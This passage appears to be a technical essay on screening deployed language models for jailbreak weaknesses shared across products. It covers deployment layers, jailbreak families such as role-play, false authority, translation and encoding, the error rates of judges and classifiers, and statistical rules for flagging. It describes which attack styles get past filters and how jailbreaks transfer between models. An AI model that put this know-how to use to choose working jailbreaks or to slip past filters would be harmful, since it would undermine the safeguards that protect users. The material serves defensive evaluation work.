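# Screening for vulnerabilities shared by many deployed AI models

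## What makes a vulnerability shared, and what counts as an instance

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a chemical weapon, and often add filters around the model as a further safeguard. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Because many products are built on the same few models, one jailbreak can work on thousands of products at once.

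A vulnerability is shared when many deployments are weak to the same family of related jailbreaks at the same time. Screening has to find these weaknesses and distinguish them from faults that affect a single product, because the remedies differ. An operator can rewrite a careless instruction in its own product, but a fault in a model that many products use calls for retraining or a new filter for every customer. That filter will also block some harmless requests from customers who never had the problem.

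### The layers of a deployed instance

Users interact with a deployed instance, which is one running configuration of a model, with its weights (the numbers fixed in training), system prompt, filters, tools and settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this as $R = L(P; \phi)$, where the system $L$ returns a response $R$ to a prompt $P$, and $\phi$ is the configuration, including the system prompt and the temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each word. For testing purposes, a new $\phi$ makes a new system. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, treat a single small Google model under 100 different system prompts as 100 systems, which form one of their two test populations.

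The lowest level is the pretraining run, one complete training of a base model from random starting weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates the run from its data recipe, which is the training text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. Two runs can use the same recipe but differ in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. In the paper's experiments, which jailbreaks broke a model depended much more on the run than on the recipe, so common training data is a poor reason to presume a common weakness, and common weights are a better one.

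Post-training, the next stage, turns a base model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. If a developer serves one post-trained model to all its customers, any gap in its refusals affects all of them. Some customers fine-tune the model on their own data, which changes its weights but doesn't retrain them from scratch. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks prepared on a released model transferred best to models that other people had fine-tuned from it.

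The system prompt is text that the operator puts at the start of every conversation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as text that the model trusts more than what the user types. A weakness in the system prompt normally affects only one operator, unless many operators copy the same template.

A safety classifier is a separate model that filters inputs or outputs, blocking those it scores as harmful. *DecipherGuard* (2025) rewrote each of 1,879 unsafe prompts with ten types of jailbreak and tested four existing filters on both versions. The filters were worse at catching the jailbroken prompts than the originals. Two companies with unrelated models can share this kind of weakness if they use the same filter, though the harm follows only if both models also comply with the prompts that get through.

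Tools are functions that a model can call, such as a web search or a mail program. Timm and colleagues list tool definitions and tool results among the places where an attacker can insert text, and note that models sometimes treat this text as more authoritative than the user's. A connector that many products install could in principle give all of them the same weakness. Their tests sent only chat messages, so they did not measure this possibility.

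One layer can also hide a weakness in another. Suppose a jailbreak works on a model's weights, but one operator's filter recognises the prompt and blocks it. A tester using the public interface records a refusal. Helm and colleagues score responses this way, counting both provider blocks and empty replies as refusals. This is the right way to measure how the whole instance behaves, but the score doesn't show whether the weights themselves are vulnerable. The weakness remains and can be exploited again when the operator changes filters or exempts a trusted customer.

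How much a filter hides also depends on the attack method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a guard model that let through 3% of attempts by an automated genetic search and about 19% of attempts by an automated family of attacks in which a language model wrote the prompts. The second family's higher success rate cannot be explained by extra effort, since it tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per harmful behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search. An operator who had tested the guard only against the genetic search would have thought it blocked nearly all attacks.

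### Universal, transferable, successful

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of a jailbreak: the hazard, which is the kind of harm at stake, and the attack, which is the means of getting the model to produce it. The same attack can be used for requests about weapons or about fraud. A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same technique with different wording or different harmful requests. The security vendor 0DIN groups its disclosed jailbreaks similarly. For each tactic, its *Featured Vulnerabilities* lists 34 variants, the success rate of each variant, and the affected models under the heading "blast radius".

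A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests on one model, while a transferable jailbreak found on one model also works on another. A jailbreak can have either property without the other. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one field of harm, such as biology or cybersecurity, and they test each model separately. A jailbreak could therefore be universal on one model and fail on every other. A prompt that extracts a single forbidden recipe from ten models is transferable but not universal. Screening for shared vulnerabilities mainly concerns transfer, though universality affects how much damage each affected instance can do.

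Both terms depend on the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as successful. The judge may be a person, a word list or another model. Helm and colleagues used a keyword judge, which counted a response as a success if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases and was at least 10 characters long, and a language model, which judged a sample of the responses. The two sets of rates correlated at 0.86 across models, which is high enough for ranking models but gives much less assurance about any single score.

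Two figures called "attack success rate" may measure different things, often because they are based on different numbers of tries. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a $1 - 0.99^K$ chance of working at least once in $K$ tries, which reaches 98% at 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had compared the best of 392 responses under one method with a single response under another and declared the first method stronger.

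Judge error is the other trouble. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. One system measures 0.46 and the other 0.60. These results would follow if the judge had a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A tester would conclude that the systems differ in safety when only the judge's error rates differ.

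Judges in common use are not obviously better than the one in this example. *JailMeter* (2026) scored a judge from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, at 79.7% accuracy and only 52.7% precision, so nearly half of the attacks that judge marked as successful were failures by JailMeter's standard. That standard is strict, because a response must reflect an understanding of the malicious intent and answer completely. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of success. Those differences still affect results, since one judge may reject a response that another accepts, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes after comparing six judges.

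### Three tasks and two errors

The table below gives invented attack success rates, in per cent, for four jailbreak families on five instances. Instances 1 to 4 run on model A, and instance 4 is instance 1 with a filter added.

| Instance | Role-play | False authority | Translation | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model A, short system prompt | 71 | 66 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Model A, long customer-service prompt | 64 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
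| 3. Model A, fine-tuned for coding | 68 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Model A, short system prompt, filter | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Model B, short system prompt | 59 | 5 | 57 | 3 |

Role-play breaks every instance, including the one with the filter. Translation breaks only instance 5, and encoding breaks none. False authority is less clear-cut, since it breaks three of the four instances on model A and the fourth is safe only because of its filter.

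We read down the columns to decide which families are shared. Formal decision rules must set how high a rate has to be, and on how many instances, but role-play clearly qualifies and encoding clearly does not. We read along the rows to decide which instances are vulnerable, as Helm and colleagues do when they try to identify the most breakable systems from a few test prompts. An operator may need to know this regardless of whether anyone else has the same problem.

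Deciding which live requests belong to a flagged family means classifying text as it arrives, and does not use the table. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, states that a supervisor should block anything potentially dangerous and should not try to separate jailbreaks that work from those that do not. By that standard, a good request classifier would detect an encoding prompt sent to instance 1, even though the prompt has almost no chance of working. High accuracy at this task is not evidence that the right families were flagged.

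Screening can produce two kinds of error, false flags and missed families. A false flag marks a family, instance or request as dangerous when it is not. A developer who tested only instance 5 might see 57% for translation, declare the family shared, and put a new filter in front of all five instances. On four of them, the filter would prevent almost nothing while hindering people who want a document translated. A missed family is a shared weakness that nobody flags. A developer who tested only instance 4 would see 3% for false authority and not flag it, leaving instances 1 to 3 vulnerable to it. A conservative rule flags on little evidence, accepting more false flags to miss fewer families. A statistical rule flags only when the measured evidence passes a threshold with a stated error rate.

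Real tables are messier than the one above. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues wrote 300 harmful requests in plain form and in 35 attack styles, then ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median style succeeded 2% to 10% of the time on four of the models and 26% of the time on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. A persona attack that worked more than 90% of the time on Ministral ranked in the bottom third of styles on Llama 3.2 3B. The most successful style on Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%, ranked in the bottom third on Gemma 7B. Requests written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, ranked in the bottom quarter on all five models, much like the encoding column above.

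### Where a family ends

The columns in the invented table depend on how prompts are grouped. Grouping by wording puts near-copies of a prompt together. Software can do this easily, but attackers can evade it by rephrasing. Timm and colleagues expect public prompts to work less well when copied word for word, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, but they expect the underlying mechanism to carry over to newly constructed prompts. Grouping by technique uses the visible form, such as a role-play or a translation. Grouping by mechanism uses the reason the safeguard fails, which defenders most want to know but nobody can determine from the prompt alone.

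Most serious jailbreaks combine several techniques, which further blurs the boundaries between families. Timm and colleagues list 67 building blocks: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations of the text or medium, and 6 follow-up messages. These can be validly combined into more than $10^8$ variants. A variant that combines a persona with an encoding and an appeal to authority fits three families. Maple and colleagues use a scheme with 4 families, 8 categories and 17 narrow classes, and assign every attack to exactly one class according to its dominant mechanism. 0DIN attaches several labels instead, and one of its six featured tactics has five. Using a single label makes attacks easier to count but leaves out the secondary techniques, one of which may be what makes the attack succeed.

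Researchers who say they sort attacks by mechanism still end up with different families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups jailbreaks into seven families by the primary mechanism that bypasses safety. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input, re-sorted that scheme into its own and found that most of the 31 subcategories describe how an attacker builds the prompt. It split the family of "goal-conflicting attacks" into instruction manipulation and output coercion. For multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread the request over a conversation, *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) groups attacks by intent and cautions that a shared label means a shared objective, not the same procedure.

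How broadly a family of techniques is defined affects what gets flagged as a shared vulnerability. A family that succeeds 30% of the time on every instance may combine one technique that succeeds 60% of the time with another, tried equally often, that never succeeds. A flag on the whole family would then be wrong about the second technique. But if the family is divided too finely, each part will have too few attempts to support a conclusion.

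If successful jailbreaks left a common trace inside the network, that trace could help settle which attacks count as instances of the same vulnerability. Kirch and colleagues tested for one with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They did not predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak, since nearly all the prompts were. On attack styles seen in training, accuracy passed 80% on three models and was around 70% or higher on the other two.

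Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful styles and retrained the probes with one style left out each time. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and on the omitted style mean accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the model and probe type. For Ministral, it was 74% to 79%. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, and that these features also vary from model to model. If that is right, a defence or detector's success against one family of attacks is little evidence that it will work against another.

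I would not stretch the result further than that.

The success labels came from the HarmBench judge and include any errors it made, although Kirch and colleagues report that it agreed fairly well with a second automatic judge (rank correlation 0.82). They also acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes were too simple to detect. The difficulty may also lie in predicting whether an attack will succeed rather than in recognising attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out whole attack families in the same way when training a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt, and the detector still caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families, with no false alarms. However, that detector only had to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, and all four attack families had the same goal.

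## Rules for deciding that a vulnerability is shared

After trying several jailbreak families on several instances, a tester needs a rule for turning the success counts into flags. A conservative rule raises a flag after a single success, while a statistical rule does so only when the successes exceed what chance and judge error would produce.

One invented example illustrates all of the rules. A tester tries each of 60 families 10 times on each of 20 deployed instances, which makes 200 attempts per family and 12,000 in all. Ten families are real weaknesses on at least one instance, and the other 50 are harmless, meaning that every instance refuses every attempt. The judge wrongly scores 2% of refusals as successes, so a harmless family averages four apparent successes. This error rate is realistic. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 responses,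 it had scored 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. The initial assumptions are that the judge's errors are independent and that it never misses a real success.

### Flagging on one success

The simplest conservative rule is to flag an attack family on every instance with the same weights as soon as one attempt from that family succeeds on any of them. This assumes that the success was real and that the other instances share the weakness. Chang and colleagues found some support for the second assumption. The rates at which individual prompts broke two models correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, and at 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same data. However, they compared models, not finished products with their own filters.

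The assumption that the success was real fails quickly. If the judge has a false positive rate $f$, a harmless family shows at least one success in $n$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.02$ and $n = 200$ this is 98%, so the rule flags about 49 of the 50 harmless families. A harmless family is already more likely than not to be flagged after 35 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts only adds false flags.

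*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows the same effect on real models. Repeating harmful requests unchanged gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper leaves open whether the extra successes come from models that occasionally comply or from incoherent answers that the judge misclassifies.

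A tester can make the rule usable by confirming each success before acting on it. Suppose a second judge also errs on 2% of refusals, independently of the first. Both judges then pass only 0.04% of refusals, so the chance of flagging a harmless family drops to 8%, or about four families in 50. Two judges built on similar models will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Confirmation is still worth the effort, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains. If a procedure has a false positive probability of $\varepsilon$, one reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce such output by $1/\varepsilon$. This is strong evidence that one instance can produce harmful output, but weak evidence about how many instances will.

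A stricter conservative rule counts every untested instance as affected. This rule is based on general precaution, not on any published screening procedure. It is practical because, as Helm and colleagues point out, a full evaluation often takes thousands of prompts and every new configuration needs its own. Most instances will therefore be flagged without being tested, so the rule needs a way to clear flags, or they could never be removed. If an instance refuses all of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 refusals in a row. For 60 families on 20 instances, that comes to 70,800 attempts, nearly six times the budget in the example.

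### Requiring more successes than the judge's errors would produce

A statistical rule can flag a family when the lower confidence bound on its success rate lies above the judge's false positive rate. For $s$ successes in $n$ attempts and $\hat p = s/n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. *The Great Pretender* (2026) prefers it to the simpler normal approximation because it holds up when success rates are near 0 or 1, as they often are for jailbreaks. It assumes independent attempts with the same chance of success. Ten successes in 200 give an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%, which lies wholly above the judge's 2%.

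The exact calculation asks how often a harmless family would reach $k$ successes through judge error alone:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}f^{\,j}(1-f)^{n-j}.$$

This probability is the family's p-value. It is 4.9% for eight successes, 2.0% for nine and 0.75% for ten. The lower end of the Wilson interval is already above 2% at eight successes, where the p-value is 4.9%, although a bound at this confidence level should wrongly flag only 2.5% of harmless families. The exact calculation is safer when rates are this low.

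Both versions depend on knowing $f$. Timm and colleagues measured 2.3%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 4.4%, and estimated 7.6% for requests about chemical threats. If the true rate were 4.4%, a rule that requires ten successes would flag a harmless family 39% of the time, and at 7.6% it would flag one more than 90% of the time. A tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each field of harm.

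None of this establishes how many instances have the weakness. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) gives a lower confidence bound of $(a/2)^{1/N}$ on the underlying proportion when all $N$ independent votes agree, where $a$ is the error level. At $a = 0.05$, the bound exceeds one half only when $N$ is at least 6. The same formula applies to instances picked at random, so breaking five out of five is not enough evidence, at that error level, that a family breaks most instances.

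FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the leaderboard of Timm and colleagues, uses a related written rule. For each model and field of harm, a jailbreak variant must succeed on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of the full set of 72. The first stage screens out most weak variants with only 8 requests. A variant that works on 75% of requests passes this stage 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes 6% of the time.

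The last stage is a plain cut-off with no confidence bound, so a variant whose true rate is exactly 75% passes slightly more than half the time. For their estimates of what an attacker would spend, Timm and colleagues use a proper test of whether a success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$ by a margin $\delta$. The number of attempts it needs is

$$n=\left(\frac{z_a\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}+z_b\sqrt{(\tau+\delta)(1-\tau-\delta)}}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

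where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the normal quantiles for the accepted rates of false flags and misses. With $\tau = 0.75$, $\delta = 0.10$, a 5% false-flag rate and a 20% miss rate, $n$ is 103.

Judge error also makes FAR.AI's rule stricter than it looks, because the judge missed 23.6% of true successes in the validation sample. If that rate applied evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured average of 75%.

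### Correcting for sixty families

A threshold of nine successes gives each harmless family a 2% chance of being flagged, so 50 such families produce one false flag on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 60 tests and an allowed error rate of 5%, a family is flagged only if its p-value is at most $0.05/60$, or about 0.00083, which takes 12 successes. The correction keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

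Holm's version gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer families. It compares the smallest p-value with $a/F$, where $F$ is the number of tests, the next smallest with $a/(F-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, a family still needs 12 successes to be flagged, even after all ten real families have passed.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

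$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i\,q}{F},$$

and flags the first $i$ families. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or, in a technical sense, positively dependent. Suppose $q = 0.05$ and the ten real families all have strong evidence against them. An eleventh then needs a p-value below $11 \times 0.05/60$, or 0.0092, which ten successes supply. At ten successes the tester expects 0.37 false flags among the 50 harmless families, roughly one in every three screenings of this size.

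The final column of the table concerns a family that works half the time on a single instance and never on the other 19.

| Rule | Successes needed | Chance of flagging a harmless family | False flags expected among 50 | Chance of missing the one-instance family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 1 of 200 | 98% | 49 | Almost none |
| Exact bound, no correction | 9 of 200 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 45% |
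| Benjamini–Hochberg, other real families found | 10 of 200 | 0.75% | 0.37 | 61% |
| Bonferroni over 60 families | 12 of 200 | 0.08% | 0.04 | 85% |
| Bonferroni over 1,200 family–instance pairs | 4 of 10 on any instance | 0.06% | 0.03 | 16% |

The one-instance family averages about nine successes, five from the weak instance and four from judge error on the others, so a threshold of ten misses it more often than not. That may be acceptable for a screen meant to find only shared weaknesses. The miss is serious if the weak instance serves most of the users, or if the tester included only one instance of a vulnerable model that many other products use.

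Testing each instance separately finds this family 84% of the time, even after a Bonferroni correction for all 1,200 pairs. But it often misses a weakness that has a low success rate on every instance. If a family succeeds on 6% of attempts on every instance, the pooled count reaches ten about 95% of the time, but at least one instance reaches four successes in ten attempts only about 10% of the time. A tester who cares about both patterns can run both tests and split the allowed error between them.

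Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together, and published practice tends to be lenient. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applies Holm's method within groups of three comparisons, though the paper runs about thirty tests, and acknowledges that this is generous. The smallest p-value in each group has to be below 0.017, whereas a correction over all thirty would require one below 0.0017. *PACE* (2026), on defences for agents that use tools, also specifies Holm's method within groups. It does not pool attack success across benchmarks that define success differently. Screening needs the same precaution, because a family's 200 attempts can be meaningfully combined only if one definition of success covers them all. For a screen, the natural group to correct over is every family that the tester would have been willing to flag.

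### Stopping early

These thresholds assume that the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. In practice, testers watch the results as they arrive and stop when they feel convinced or run out of money. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which audits how models read price charts, warns that standard fixed-size tests are invalid when the data determine the stopping point. A tester who checks the count after every attempt has up to 200 chances to flag a harmless family by mistake.

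E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the family is harmless, so it can become large only with small probability. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that independent e-values can be multiplied and remain valid, which is not generally true of p-values. For a family under test, one suitable running product is

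$$E_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_1}{f}\right)^{x_t}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-f}\right)^{1-x_t},$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the judge scores attempt $t$ as a success and 0 otherwise, and $p_1$ is a success rate that the tester would consider worrying. The chance that a harmless family ever pushes $E_n$ up to $1/a$ is at most $a$, however often the tester looks.

With $p_1 = 0.2$, each success multiplies the product by 10 and each failure multiplies it by 0.82. After a Bonferroni correction for 60 families, the product has to reach 1,200. Four successes within the first 14 attempts are enough. A family that the judge scores as successful 60% of the time reaches 1,200 after about seven attempts on average, far fewer than the planned 200.

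Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, uses the same product and adds a lower limit at which testing stops without a flag. For a single family, with a 5% chance of a false flag and a 10% chance of a miss, that limit is 0.105, which the product reaches after twelve failures in a row. The tester can then use the remaining 188 attempts elsewhere, as long as a success rate well below 20% is acceptable.

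Red teams also choose each prompt based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) therefore uses e-values, which control false positives even when nobody knows how the tester picks prompts or decides to stop. This control still assumes that the judge gives a harmless family at most a 2% chance of an apparent success on each new attempt, whatever has happened before. Errors that repeat on the same instance violate this assumption. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles dependent trials by scoring independent blocks. In the example, each instance could be one block if the instances are independent.

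*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) presents another way to reduce sampling, an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose which prompt to try next. The algorithm needed fewer samples than a uniform allocation. Its statistical model assumes that prompts are independent, which is hard to defend for near-copies within one jailbreak family.

### Why related instances give less evidence

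Ten attempts on one instance resemble each other more than ten attempts on ten instances do. If an instance's system prompt happens to block a technique, all ten attempts will probably fail for the same reason. Kaur gives the standard correction for such clusters. With $m$ attempts per instance and a correlation $r$ between attempts on the same instance,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With $m = 10$ and $r = 0.5$, the 200 attempts count as about 36 independent ones. If none succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 8%, rather than 1.5%.

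Kaur calls putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a binomial formula in this way a heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each instance has its own success rate drawn from a common distribution. For the same figures, that model gives an upper bound of about 5%. The heuristic is too cautious here, and the naive bound is too low by a factor of more than three.

Correlation also changes the false-flag rates in the table. Suppose the judge still errs on 2% of refusals but its errors cluster, with $r = 0.5$, because one instance refuses in a style that the judge tends to misclassify. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance that a harmless family shows any success falls from 98% to 69%, but the chance that it reaches ten successes rises from 0.75% to 13%. With a threshold of ten, the tester can then expect about seven false flags among the 50 harmless families, compared with fewer than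 one under independence.

Published results rarely allow readers to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. The card did not give the total number of bad responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

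The correction so far treats the 20 instances as independent, which overstates the effective sample size if they share weights. Suppose ten run on one model and ten on another, and any two attempts on the same model correlate at 0.5. Each cluster now holds 100 attempts, and the 200 attempts are equivalent to about four independent ones. They may describe those two models well, but they provide very little evidence about models in general. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) derives the same limit for language models that supply starting estimates for a regression. If each of $M$ models has its own bias with variance $\sigma_b^2$, the uncertainty of the pooled estimate cannot fall below $\sigma_b^2/M$, however many times a researcher samples each model.

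Two instances can also fail together without a common flaw, because some harmful requests are easier to get past any model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the probability that two safeguards, breached at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both fail on the same input:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails half the time, both fail on 25% of inputs when $\rho = 0$ and on about 40% when $\rho = 0.62$. The study's value of 0.62 came from running the same attack twice on a model with no safeguard at all and comparing which harmful behaviours succeeded. No pair of safeguards agreed with each other more than that by an amount the study could measure. After the researchers accounted for how easily each behaviour could be elicited, 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard model disappeared. A tester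 who finds that two instances fail on the same requests should therefore first check how well one instance agrees with itself.

### Pooling instances in one model

A hierarchical model estimates the success rate on each instance and the variation between instances together. For one family, let $y_i$ be the number of successes in $m$ attempts on instance $i$:

$$y_i\sim\text{Binomial}(m,p_i),\qquad p_i\sim\text{Beta}\big(s\mu,\;s(1-\mu)\big).$$

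Here $\mu$ is the family's average success rate and $s$ measures how alike the instances are. It is tied to the correlation used above by $r = 1/(s+1)$. Given $\mu$ and $s$, the estimate for one instance is

$$\frac{s\mu+y_i}{s+m}.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time on average across a family, and one instance has refused all ten attempts. If instances vary a lot ($r = 0.5$, so $s = 1$), the estimated success rate for that instance is 2.7%, close to its own record of 0%. If they are more alike ($s = 10$), the estimate is 15%. An untested instance gets the family average of 30% instead of being counted as affected. The tester can then flag the vulnerability as shared if there is, say, a 90% probability that at least half the instances have success rates above 20%. Those three numbers are policy choices and can't be derived from the model.

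The benefit is greatest where there are few observations. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of structure to estimate how often a model answers correctly in different subject areas. It explains that estimates for areas with few observations draw on data from the other areas, while estimates for well-tested areas rely mainly on their own data. But the structure assumes that nothing known in advance sets some instances apart. When some instances share weights and others do not, the statistical model needs another level that groups instances by their weights. Otherwise, it will use evidence from some instances to estimate the vulnerability of others that have little in common with them.

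Pooling can also correct for prompts that resemble each other. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning, gives each group a single success probability, and weights the groups equally. It tests two small open models on four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

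On one of the four sets, the plain averages were 31% for one model and 21% for the other. One version of the grouped model gave 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference came from repeated prompts. Groups labelled by people gave 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The result supports correcting for similar prompts, but it shows how much the answer can depend on how the prompts are grouped.

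Software for such models already exists. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested structure. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods which ignore this structure gave biased estimates. On a benchmark for agents, hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. The paper adds that AI evaluators still rarely use hierarchical models.

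### Setting the threshold by cost

Error levels such as 5% are conventions. To choose a threshold on the merits, a tester needs the cost of a false flag, $C_{\text{false}}$, and the cost of a missed family, $C_{\text{miss}}$. If $p$ is the probability that the family is a real shared weakness, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and not flagging has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

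$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Kaur derives an equivalent rule for deciding whether to release a model. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release the model only if the probability of elevated risk is below about 1%. If the regulator starts with a 50% probability of elevated risk, getting to that level takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer when the worrying rate of harm is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. It takes 92,097 prompts when those rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

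In the worked example, 10 of the 60 families are real if a weakness on even one instance counts, so $p$ is 16.7% before any testing. The rule "any success flags" marks essentially all ten real families and about 49 harmless ones, so a flagged family has a 16.9% chance of being real, barely higher than before the test. If a miss is more than five times as bad as a false flag, the cost rule favours flagging all 60 families without running a test. If it is less than 4.9 times as bad, the rule favours leaving even the flagged families alone.

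The number of successes is far more informative than whether there was any success. A harmless family produces exactly one success in 200 about 7% of the time, and the one-instance family does so about 0.02% of the time. One success is fewer than judge error alone would usually produce, so it is evidence that the family is harmless. Kaur similarly argues that when the worrying hypothesis predicts many harmful answers on a benchmark, seeing only one favours the safer hypothesis. Even if all ten real families were of the one-instance kind, the probability that a family with a single success is real would be below 0.1%.

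The ten-success rule separates the families better. Suppose five of the ten real families break many instances and always reach the threshold, and the other five are the one-instance kind. Then about 95% of the flagged families and about 6% of the unflagged ones are real. Acting on these flags is right as long as a miss is no more than about 16 times as bad as a false flag. Above that ratio, under the cost rule, it is better to flag the remaining families too.

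A developer who puts the ratio at 100 to 1, as in Kaur's example, would thus flag every family, and the flags would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. The developer could still rank the families by multiplying each one's probability by the harm it could do.

The conservative rule therefore works best when someone has verified the success, the possible harm is severe, and the response is easy to apply and reverse. It suits a temporary filter against a confirmed jailbreak for weapons instructions, but not retraining a model for every customer because a refusal-phrase judge passed one answer. The prior probability matters as much as the consequences of a wrong decision, so a threshold that works for families in a laboratory can be badly wrong for single requests in live traffic, where attacks are rare.

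### Rules in documented use

The clearest written example is the three-stage rule from FAR.AI, an outside tester. It determines whether a jailbreak is universal on one model in one field of harm, but not whether many deployments share the weakness. The Wilson intervals and Holm corrections come from research papers, and *HiBayES* comes from a government institute. The rule that counts untested instances as affected and the cost threshold as applied to jailbreak families are supported only by the general reasoning above.

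None of these works documents a model developer using any of the rules to decide that a vulnerability is shared, though developers may well have unpublished rules of their own. An outsider also could not easily apply the rules to the figures that developers release. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none that reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

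## Experiments on how far a jailbreak carries from one model to another

Testers never try a jailbreak on every instance, so most reports of a shared vulnerability rely partly on the inference that a jailbreak that worked on one instance will work on others. That inference is more or less reliable depending on the cause of the weakness, which may be learned weights, training data or a filter that the instances share.

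### Same weights, same data, or neither

Chang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they could vary one of these causes at a time. They started from DataDecide, a public collection that includes three complete pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. The three runs of a recipe use the same 100 billion tokens of text but differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. All 75 base models have 1 billion parameters. They gave each model the same safety post-training twice, shuffling the training examples differently each time, which produced 150 models.

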